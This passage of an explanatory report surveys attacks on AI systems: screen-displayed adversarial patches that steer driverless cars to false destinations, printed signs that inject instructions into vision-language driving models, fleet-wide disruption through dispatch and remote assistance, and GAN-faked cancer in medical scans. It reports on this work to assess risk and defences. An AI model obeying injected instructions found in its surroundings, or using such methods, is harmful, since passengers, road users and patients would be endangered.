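Other sensors or a map can also override an error. A car that has the stop sign in its map does not depend on the camera to find it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, an attack on a sign leads to a traffic violation only if the car lacks this map data. Even then, running a stop sign at an empty crossing causes no collision.

Real driving software has further protections that researchers' test systems often lack. Apollo, a driving system whose code Baidu has published, uses a trained model to predict where a vehicle will go only if the vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the shape of the lane. It also smooths out small jumps in a vehicle's position and may make no prediction for one that is barely moving. One published attack placed objects around a parked car so that other cars would predict it was about to pull out. According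 to the survey, Apollo would not have made a prediction for the parked car.

Some errors grow as they pass through the software stack, as when a distant phantom vehicle leads to hard braking. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated two more cases on recorded data. First, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software treated it as a new object and dropped the car's history, which left too little data to predict its path. Second, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and a vehicle ten metres ahead disappeared from the combined sensor picture. An attacker could cause such a delay by giving the software too much to process, without having to place an object precisely.

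The survey's judgements about which errors survive are informed opinion rather than measurement. Two experts drew a diagram of each attack by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Fifteen researchers in the field then each reviewed a diagram of a paper they had written or knew well. Most considered the diagrams correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the diagrams represented uncertainty. The diagrams are useful for finding where an attack is likely to fail, but they don't show how probable that failure is.

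### Attacks on several sensors at once

The most common reason to expect an attack to fail is that the car combines data from several sensors, but few researchers have tested this. Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in Zhang and colleagues' survey had been tested against combined sensors. The other 55 may be less effective than they appear. It is also unclear how well combined sensors would work against attackers who prepare for them.

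Khan and colleagues found the same gap. Researchers tampered with a sensor's input in 41 of the 48 studies reviewed, and attacked the step that combines sensor data in only six. Some recommended combining sensors as a defence against their own attack without checking whether it would work. Most of the studies used stored data or simulations.

How an attacker would defeat sensor fusion depends on how the car combines the data. In early fusion, the software merges the raw data, for instance by laying lidar points over the camera image, and then looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and the car compares the results. If a box around an object in the camera image overlaps with a box from the lidar, the car treats them as one object. The attacker must then either fool both sensors in the same place or create a false reading in one that fits a true reading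 in the other.

Cao and colleagues designed a physical object that neither camera nor lidar software detects properly, and Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to radar. Hallyburton and colleagues altered only the lidar data. A single camera image shows an object's direction much more accurately than its distance, so a real car in the image could be anywhere along a wedge of space in front of the camera. False lidar returns inside that wedge can put the car at the wrong distance and still appear to match the image.

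Khan and colleagues also simulate their own attack, which combines infrared light aimed at the camera with false laser returns. They report that it creates phantom objects that defences for a single sensor would not detect. On a real road, an attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car and keep their effects aligned, which a digital simulation does not test.

### A screen on the car ahead

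*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack intended to take a driverless car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker's vehicle drives ahead of the car with a screen on its rear, like a van that carries advertising. Possible targets include a passenger in an unfamiliar city who wouldn't notice a wrong turn, or a vehicle carrying cash.

The attack targets cars that use one trained model for most of the steps from camera image to steering. The model takes a camera image of the road and the next point on the car's route, and predicts a series of positions for the car to drive through. Simpler software converts these positions into steering and speed. The reasons Zhang and colleagues give for errors dying out apply only partly here, because the model has no separate tracking or prediction stage to filter out a false reading.

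Each pattern on the screen is an adversarial patch that shifts the predicted positions in one direction, such as slightly left or sharply right. The attacker computes a handful of patches in advance, using software that repeatedly searches for background changes that make a patch fail and then adjusts the patch to withstand them.

A fixed patch would soon lose control of the victim, because the car responds a little differently each time and keeps steering back toward its own route. JackZebra corrects for this with a feedback loop. A camera on the attacker's vehicle films the victim behind it, and software estimates how far the victim is to the side of the attacker's route and how far its heading differs from the route's direction. The software uses these two errors to calculate a steering correction, which is larger the further the victim has strayed. The screen then shows the patch whose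 usual effect is closest to that correction. If the victim turns too little, an error remains and the screen shows a stronger patch.

In one simulated run, the victim's route turned left at a junction, but the attacker wanted the car to go straight. The car began to drift left as it approached. The screen then showed a patch for a slight right turn, which cancelled the drift, and switched to a neutral patch once the car had passed the junction. At a red light, the attacker's vehicle stops and switches the patch off so that the victim also stops normally.

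The team tested JackZebra in the driving simulator CARLA against SimLingo, a driving model that includes a small language model, and TCP, a smaller network without one. The researchers gave each of 13 routes three false destinations, which lay one, two or three junctions away. An attack counted as a success if the victim car came within a few metres of the false destination before a time limit. It succeeded on 34 of the 39 resulting routes against each model.

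The attack succeeded less often when the route had more junctions. With one junction, it worked on 12 of 13 routes against SimLingo and on all 13 against TCP. With three junctions, it worked on 10 of 13 against both. The victim may return to its own route at each junction. Most city trips cross more than three, and if the success rate kept falling at the same pace, only about four in ten attempts would succeed over ten junctions. This is a rough estimate from 13 routes, but it suggests that a short diversion is far more realistic than a trip across town.

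Some failures were simulator crashes, so the true success rate might be slightly higher. Others came from conditions common on real streets. Traffic lights and other vehicles kept the attacker from staying in front of the victim, and some roads were too narrow for the two vehicles to stay in formation. The feedback loop seems to matter more than the precision of any one patch. Roughly a quarter of the patch changes did not move the steering in the intended direction, yet most of the cars still arrived where the attacker wanted.

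Weather could defeat the attack. On one route, Sun and colleagues tried 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim failed to complete the attacker's route in three of them. Heavy rain blurred the patch in the victim's camera, both at noon and at sunset. Under a cloudy sunset, the low sun reflected off the attacker's vehicle and changed the colours of the patch. Denser traffic made no difference on this route, but one route is weak evidence that traffic doesn't matter.

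The hijacked cars braked hard less often than cars that followed the same route without an attack, and they ran no red lights. They broke the rules at two of five stop signs, where they stopped once behind the attacker's vehicle but not again at the sign. The researchers inferred from this driving behaviour that passengers would be unlikely to notice the hijacking, but they did not test this with passengers. Someone following the trip on a phone would notice a wrong turn even if the car drove smoothly.

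The main results assume that the attacker has the weights of the victim's driving model, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker could obtain them from the car's make and model, which is doubtful for a robotaxi company that keeps its software private. They also tried patches made for one version of TCP on two other versions, using four routes. One version followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the other did so on two of the four. All three versions use the same type of image-processing network, so the test is more like attacking a car after a software update than attacking another company's car.

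The team then added a filter that blurs areas with unusually abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are typical of patches. On routes with one junction, it reduced the attack's success from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. This overstates the protection, because in four of the five failed attacks the victim covered 98 to 99% of the attacker's route and drifted away just before the end. A passenger would still have ended up close to the wrong place.

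Outside the simulator, the researchers tested a small model car that had a camera and ran the TCP model. A second model car drove ahead with a phone on its back to display the patches. Although the victim car was instructed to drive straight, the patches turned its wheels by an average of about 20 degrees to the left or 10 to 13 degrees to the right, depending on the patch and the room. The test shows that the patches can work when seen through a real camera under indoor lighting. It did not include junctions or a destination, and each run lasted less than 20 seconds, so the success rates for whole routes come from simulation alone.

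### Signs for cars that read

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and answers in words. Developers hope such a model can handle situations that rarely occur in training data, because it can reason about them. The model might describe the pedestrians on a crossing, conclude that the car must wait, and give the command "stop", which other software carries out.

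A model that can read text in its surroundings can also follow text put up to mislead it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed printed instructions in view of such models. This is prompt injection through a camera, and the same weakness affects language models that handle patients' files. In one example, a car was waiting for pedestrians to cross when it was shown a sign with an instruction to turn left. The model still identified the pedestrians but ordered the turn, and its output gave following the traffic signals as the reason.

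An arbitrary sign does not always work. Burbano and colleagues found that the same word could fail in one colour scheme and succeed in another, so they had a second language model suggest short phrases, tested these on the target, and then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. They chose each sign to work across several images of a scene because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

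Their attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must know its system prompt, the instructions the developer gives the model before it receives any images. The researchers argue that companies often disclose these instructions in product documents or let them leak. The attacker must also be able to send the model many test images. Anyone can do this with a commercial model available online, but probably not with a model that runs only inside one company's cars.

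The driving test used DriveLM, a system that shows a vision-language model pictures from six cameras and asks it a series of questions, ending with what the car should do. The signs made OpenAI's GPT-4o give the attacker's command in 81.8% of cases, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, in about 55%. The test used still photographs of real streets with the signs added digitally. No car was driven, and the success rates count the models' wrong answers.

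The researchers also photographed a corridor with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. A second robot blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. They put a printed sign on or beside that robot. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model issued the command the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. The researchers had not used the table's street images to design the signs.

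| Test by Burbano and colleagues | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the street images even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never gave that answer without a sign, so nearly all of its 81.9% rate is due to the sign. GPT-4o was the better model but was easier to hijack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its being better at reading text in images. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

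GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the obstacle in the corridor. In one answer, the model noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then ordered the vehicle forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Better object detection would not have prevented the error, since the model had the right information but gave more weight to the sign.

### How a sign differs from a patch

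A patch's colours and shapes form a pattern that people can't read but that disturbs the calculations inside a particular model. A different model may not react to it. When a vision-language model is shown a sign, it reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as an instruction, so a driving model that doesn't process language is unaffected. JackZebra could affect both SimLingo and TCP because both respond to camera images, whether or not they use language.

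A sign that works through its meaning is also more robust than a patch. It stays legible from different angles and in poor print, whereas rain or a reflection can destroy a patch's fine structure. In single examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled GPT-4o. But people can read a sign too, so they may notice the attack. A foreign language reduces this risk only where few people speak it.

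Burbano and colleagues compared patches with signs on a task in which a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. A patch that covered 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one that covered 64% succeeded in only 40%. Signs succeeded in 66 to 73% of cases. Signs did better, but the researchers tested the two methods on different language models, and a drone choosing between two roofs faces a different task from a car in traffic. JackZebra's results show that patches can be very effective against models that turn images into steering.

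### From test systems to robotaxis

Neither team tested a commercial robotaxi. The car attacked in JackZebra's simulations had a front camera, a satellite receiver, inertial sensors and a speedometer. Most robotaxis also have lidar, radar and a detailed map.

Lidar and radar would probably not stop JackZebra by themselves. JackZebra makes the car take a turn that is open to traffic but leads to the wrong place. Sensor cross-checks catch contradictions, such as an obstacle that only one sensor detects, but JackZebra doesn't fake or hide any obstacles. Lidar and radar would correctly confirm that there is a vehicle ahead and that the road is clear.

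The map is a more serious barrier. In a conventional driving stack, separate software chooses the route on the map, and the planner follows the lanes on that route. A pattern in the camera image cannot directly change the route. If the car missed a turn, localisation would detect within seconds that it was on the wrong street, and the planner would work out a way back.

A correct route does not protect a car if the misled model also decides whether to follow it. SimLingo and TCP received the next point on their original route throughout the attack, but the patches overrode it. A robotaxi needs a planner or monitor that can act on the map without going through that model. Sun and colleagues recommend a similar check that compares camera data with maps, satellite positions and inertial sensors over a longer stretch of driving.

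Tesla's robotaxis are closer to the systems in these tests because they drive by camera, without lidar, and rely heavily on trained networks. That makes them a more plausible target for JackZebra than Waymo's cars, but an attacker would still need Tesla's model or a close copy of it, and patches that work on one camera would have to work even when the car also uses its other cameras.

CHAI can work only if a language model has some control over the driving. A company might consult one only in unusual situations, such as roadworks where a worker directs traffic with a handheld sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that autonomous vehicles have struggled with such workers, which is a good reason to add a model that can read. A car that ignored writing would lose this benefit, but the car has no obvious way to verify that a person holding a sign is a road worker.

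An independent braking system based on lidar would probably stop the car before it hit an obstacle, regardless of the language model's command. This would block the attack from the corridor test, but not an instruction to turn into an empty street, where nothing would be in the way. To block that instruction, the car would again have to compare it with the planned route and decide whether a detour was justified.

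JackZebra also requires a driver and a vehicle with a large screen for the whole diversion. The attacker's vehicle stays directly in front of the victim's cameras throughout, so any footage the operator keeps could show its number plate.

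## What can an attacker do to a whole fleet at once?

All the robotaxis of one company get their orders, maps and software from the same servers and rely on the same group of workers for help. An attacker who took over or overloaded one of these shared services could affect hundreds of cars within an hour. By contrast, a van with a screen can mislead the car behind it, and a false satellite signal reaches only the cars nearby. Three recent events in San Francisco and Wuhan give some idea of the effects of a fleet-wide attack, although there is no sign that anyone broke into a computer in any of them.

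### What a robotaxi gets from outside

A robotaxi gets its trip orders from the operator's dispatch system, so an attacker inside that system could send many cars to the wrong places at once. Cars usually store their map on board, but the operator sends map updates to the whole fleet. An attacker who marked a street as closed in one of those updates could keep every car out of it.

Attackers gain the most power through software updates, the route Kaspersky's researchers used in their audit, because updates can change how a car drives. A malicious update also lasts until the operator replaces it, whereas a dispatch jam clears once the extra orders stop.

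All of this travels over a mobile connection to the operator's servers, the "cloud". Cutting the connection may make the cars stop, but it doesn't let an attacker choose where they go.

### What a remote worker can tell a car

On 4 February 2026, a US Senate committee questioned Waymo and Tesla about their remote workers. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, confirmed that some of the workers who advise its cars are in the Philippines but could not say how many, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies the day before, and their replies give more detail.

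Most of the companies let remote workers advise a vehicle but not drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only give information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Motional gave the example of a car stuck in a crowded pick-up area. The car stops and proposes a plan, and the worker either approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.

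According to Waymo's letter, a car starts the exchange by sending a request to a pool of workers, who take the next request from any car rather than watching particular ones. They may check whether a car is empty or clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer normally takes seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a worker answers, and can reject the worker's advice.

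Waymo had about 70 workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Around half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars, so if Waymo has kept the same number of workers on duty, each now serves about 60. Only the US staff handle collisions and talk to the police.

Tesla gives its workers more power. They can change a car's path or destination, restart its systems, unlock its doors and nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph, but they can take over only when it is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo has a weaker tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and says it has never used the tool outside training.

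The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on their replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and worker, excluding the time the worker needs to think.

| Company | Where the workers are | The most they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Advise; move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
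| Tesla | Texas, California | Drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms to the car |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Approve or suggest a path | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited advice | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give advice | Not given |

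None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 70 workers are plenty or barely enough. Motional gave only a breakdown by type of request, in which unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but the breakdown doesn't show how many requests remain. In March, Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

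### Could someone capture an assistance centre?

Markey's main worry was a physical attack abroad. *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports his warning that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Peña replied at the hearing that the car always does the driving and that nobody can connect to it and drive it remotely. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Lars Moravy of Tesla said outsiders cannot access the core layer containing his company's driving controls.

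Moravy's answer is hard to reconcile with the letter Tesla sent seven weeks later, which describes remote driving at up to 10 mph. Tesla may mean that a worker's commands still pass through the car's software, which must first grant access and then enforces the speed limit. But a worker in an office can still steer the car, and most listeners would not have understood that from the hearing.

Markey's claim goes too far for Waymo's overseas centres. If the letter is accurate, an intruder at a desk in the Philippines cannot pick a car and steer it. They have to wait for a request, can use only the tools that the worker's account allows, and deal with one car at a time. About 35 people work there at once, so an attacker who took over every desk could mislead perhaps 35 cars at any moment. To reach thousands, an attacker would have to take over the servers behind the desks and answer requests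 automatically, which they could do from any country.

The car's ability to reject advice is a weaker safeguard than the companies suggest. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, cites another case in Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), in which a Waymo worker told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when it had already turned red. A car can probably detect that a suggested path runs into a cyclist, but it is less able to reject bad advice when it asked for help because it didn't understand the situation.

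The companies encrypt the connection and make workers log in with more than a password; Waymo and Tesla require a physical security device. These measures stop an outsider from posing as a worker, but they don't stop an attacker who is a worker or is standing behind one who has already logged in. Waymo also logs every exchange, and TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its programme in 2025. The audit covered training, daily practice and cybersecurity, but Waymo doesn't describe any test of what a hostile worker could do.

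### What happens when the cloud does the driving

Waymo says it avoids remote driving partly because delays matter much more when a person or computer elsewhere is controlling the car. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) measured this with a Duckiebot, a small educational robot, on an indoor-scale track with three stop signs. The robot sent its camera images to a server, which detected the signs and lane markings, worked out the speed and steering, and sent commands back. The researchers then slowed the connection or dropped some of the data.

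With 100 milliseconds of added delay, the robot swerved slightly at the corners but stopped at all three signs. With 150 milliseconds it missed all three, and with 250 it left its lane and could not always finish the lap. Losing 2% of the data packets made it miss two signs. At 0.5% loss, the researchers write that the robot obeyed every sign, but their table shows a miss at the third. They report a single pass or fail for each sign, so small differences between conditions mean little.

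Al Islam and El-Wakeel also altered the camera images on the server, assuming an attacker who knew everything about the detection model. Before the attack, the model found 68% of the objects in the test images, and 73% of its detections were correct. After the stronger of two attacks, with changes too small for a person to see, those figures fell to 15% and 22%. They argue that altered images and a poor connection would be worse together, but they do not report a drive with both.

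Connection delays comparable to Waymo's made the robot run stop signs because it could do nothing without the server. A Waymo brakes using its own computers, so the same delay makes its remote advice slightly out of date but doesn't delay its braking. The results are a reason not to move steering and braking into the cloud, but they provide little evidence of how today's robotaxis would behave if someone slowed their connection.

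### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and mobile networks failed, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

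In January, Waymo gave state regulators no figures for the stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count of stoppages is probably safer to use, because a single car could stall at several junctions in one evening.

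People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He also argued that regulators should demand proof that the fleet could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). His point also applies to attacks, since someone who disabled a district's traffic lights could have caused the same backlog without accessing any of Waymo's systems.

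Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. The company later began an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, which should reduce unnecessary requests. The instruction to pull over was sensible, but an attacker who could send it could take the fleet out of service with a command the cars are supposed to obey.

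### How long the last car waits

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, 50 workers are on duty, and each answer takes two minutes. The workers can answer 50 cars every two minutes, so the last cars get an answer after 40 minutes and the average car after 21.

The total time is the number of cars times the time per answer, divided by the number of workers. The table applies this to several cases, rounding the number of cars per worker up to a whole number. The last two cases use Waymo's figures from February, but both answer times are assumptions, and the cars are unlikely to all send requests at the same time.

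| Cars asking at once | Workers | Time per answer | Last car has its answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 3,000 | 70 | 2 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 3,000 | 70 | 20 seconds | 14 minutes |

Even requests spread out over time can cause long waits. Fifty workers who need two minutes per answer can handle 25 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and the workers keep up. If each car's requests double to two an hour, about 33 arrive every minute and the line grows by roughly eight a minute. After half an hour, up to 250 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach a worker.

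Real queues could be shorter or longer than this. They shrink when cars resolve their problems without help. But Waymo matches each request only with a worker trained for that type, so some of the 70 may be unable to help with a particular problem. Cars that stop to wait can also block others, which then request help too. An attacker could also lengthen the queue by cutting off an assistance centre. Waymo passes the work to its remaining centres, but with half the workers, the wait would double.

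### The night the cars stopped in Wuhan

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan began stopping at around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026. In a preliminary finding, the police blamed a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times reported no injuries, and Baidu did not immediately comment.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press commentary published 100 days later, puts the number of stopped cars at about 80 to 100. It attributes the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Several other vehicles then rear-ended stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, until traffic police helped.

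The commentary gives no source for the lost connection, and the police did not confirm it. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped in the same evening, but a faulty update or a server error could also explain it. It is also unclear how much of the fleet stopped. *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* (Singh) cites a Reuters report of more than 1,000 driverless Baidu cars in the city, while the Los Angeles Times says there were hundreds. If the larger figure is right, only about a tenth of the fleet stopped, perhaps because the others were parked or because only some cars lost their connection.

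If the press account is correct, most of the danger came from how the cars responded to losing their cloud connection. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over, and a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle such a loss themselves. If cars are programmed to stop at once when they lose the connection, even in the middle lane, an attacker who could break it could stop many cars on fast roads without sending them any commands.

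Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. According to the commentary, most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks on 9 July. Two weeks later, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that robotaxis were legally authorised again in China after a suspension of several months. This does not establish whether or when the parked cars in Wuhan returned to service. For an attacker who only wanted to hurt the company, months without service could matter more than one night of traffic jams.

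### Fifty orders for one street

Riley Walz's prank, which Hong describes, required only 50 customers and no technical skill. Most of the disruption came from Waymo's decision to disable rides overnight, since 50 blocked cars are a small part of its fleet. That was cautious, but it let a small group stop service for many more people than they could have by blocking cars alone.

Repeating the prank on a larger scale would be difficult because someone acting alone would need many accounts and ways to pay, and the operator could limit how many cars it sends to a single street. That limit wouldn't stop an intruder inside the dispatch system, who could send cars to many streets without any customer requesting them. The prank therefore shows only a small part of what false dispatch orders could do.

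### Why hundreds of safe stops are dangerous

Stopping is usually a good response when a single car's software can't handle a situation. Other drivers go around it, and a remote worker or a recovery crew soon gets it moving. This works because independent faults rarely coincide. If each of 1,000 cars stops for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours of driving, on average fewer than one is stopped at any moment. But a fault in a service that all the cars share can stop 100 of them together, even if each car is otherwise as reliable as before.

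The stopped cars then make one another harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Someone has to move the car at the front before the one behind it can leave, so answering requests one by one may not clear the street. Recovery crews also have to get through the same traffic.

Even one driverless car can delay an emergency service. When a gunman opened fire in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo stopped sideways in the road while trying to turn around and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and drove it away. Axios reports that the incident lasted less than three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences. No city has enough officers to move hundreds of cars this way during a disaster, and officers could not drive away a Cybercab, which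 has no steering wheel.

For a car without a steering wheel, remote driving may be the quickest alternative to a tow truck. Tesla defends its 10 mph remote-driving tool by saying it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. But an intruder on the company's servers would want that tool more than any other. Waymo's stricter limits would let an intruder do less, but they also leave people on the street to move more of the badly placed cars.

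## Can medical images be altered so that an AI gives the wrong diagnosis?

Researchers have repeatedly made diagnostic models give wrong answers by altering the images in two ways. The first changes the pixels so slightly that the image looks the same to a clinician but the model misreads it. The second falsifies what the image shows, for example by adding a tumour to a healthy lung, which deceives both the model and the clinician. A radiologist who looks at the image is good protection against the first method but poor protection against the second.

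### Changes too small to see

A digital image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, with three numbers per pixel if the image is in colour. The attacker looks for a small change to these numbers that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. The standard way to write this is:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and δ (delta) is the change, so x + δ is the altered image. The correct diagnosis is y, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, which the attacker does not change. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The largest change to any single pixel value is ‖δ‖∞, and ε (epsilon) is the limit the attacker sets for it. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.02 means that no value may change by more than 2% of the full range, or about five of the 255 steps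 in an ordinary digital image.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) used this limit and a common method for finding the change. The method calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. It then repeats these steps, 20 times in this paper.

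Small changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and if each shifts slightly in the direction that misleads the model most, the effects add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so ordinary image noise is very unlikely to have the same effect.

Finlayson and colleagues built three models similar to the leading ones of the time and attacked each in two ways. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has the model. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker computes the change to the image on a separately trained model and hopes it also works on the target. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

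| Model's task | Unaltered images | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in eye photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The black-box results are less alarming than they look, because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who knew nothing about a commercial product would have to guess its architecture, although the researchers argue that most medical image models use one of a few standard designs.

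They also tried visible adversarial patches, which reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, even in black-box attacks. Patches cut from ordinary medical images left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. An adversarial patch works on any image, so the researchers suggest that a dishonest eye doctor could attach one to the camera lens and make every patient appear to have the disease. They did not try this with a real camera, and anyone who looked at the photographs would see the patch.

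### Adding and removing cancer in lung scans

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a radiologist can often catch an invisible change because the model's answer does not match what the picture shows. This protection disappears if the attacker changes the signs of disease that the radiologist looks for.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered CT scans of the lungs so that an AI gave the wrong diagnosis. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of models trained together. One model produces fake images and the other learns to tell them from real ones, which makes the fakes improve during training. One pair learned to fill a gap in a scan with a cancerous nodule, and another with tissue that looked healthy. The software cuts out a small cube around the chosen spot, replaces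 the middle with new tissue that fits its surroundings, and puts the cube back. It runs without human help, so malware could use it inside a hospital network that has no internet connection.

The researchers gave 80 scans to three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience, without telling them that any had been altered. Software had added cancer to 30 and removed it from 30, and the other 20 were genuine. Each radiologist read every scan, which gave 90 readings for each kind of tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and missed it in 81 of the 90 readings of scans where it had been removed. They agreed that a third of the patients with added nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

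A screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans from which nodules had been removed. According to the paper's text, the tampering fooled the model every time, but the paper's table shows these four exceptions.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still mistook added cancers for real ones in 60 to 70% of cases and missed removals in 87 to 90%, with the ranges reflecting different figures in different parts of the paper. One radiologist had noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added nodules. A warning therefore helps somewhat with added cancers but hardly at all with removed ones, which leave nothing suspicious to see.

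The researchers also tried a cruder method, pasting nodules from real patients into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes because the pasted tissue cut across airways or had the wrong texture, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

### Falsified mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested the same idea on breast X-rays, using 4,346 images from 1,284 women. They trained a model to detect cancer, then used GANs to remove cancer from images that showed it and add it to images that did not. The model had read 363 test images correctly before the change, and it gave the opposite diagnosis on 251 of them (69.1%) afterward. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding it worked on 209 of 319.

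In a sense the model read these images correctly, since its output matched what they now showed. It was also fairly weak, and had recognised only 44 of the 74 test images with real cancer. A better model might not be harder to fool, because a model that reads images more accurately will also be more accurate in detecting what a convincing fake shows.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and falsified mammograms. Each recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and those with more experience were not clearly better. The researchers next showed them 100 pairs of real and falsified images and repeated the test with new images. Two specialists caught more fakes than before, one caught fewer, and two stayed about the same. Two also became worse at recognising real images.

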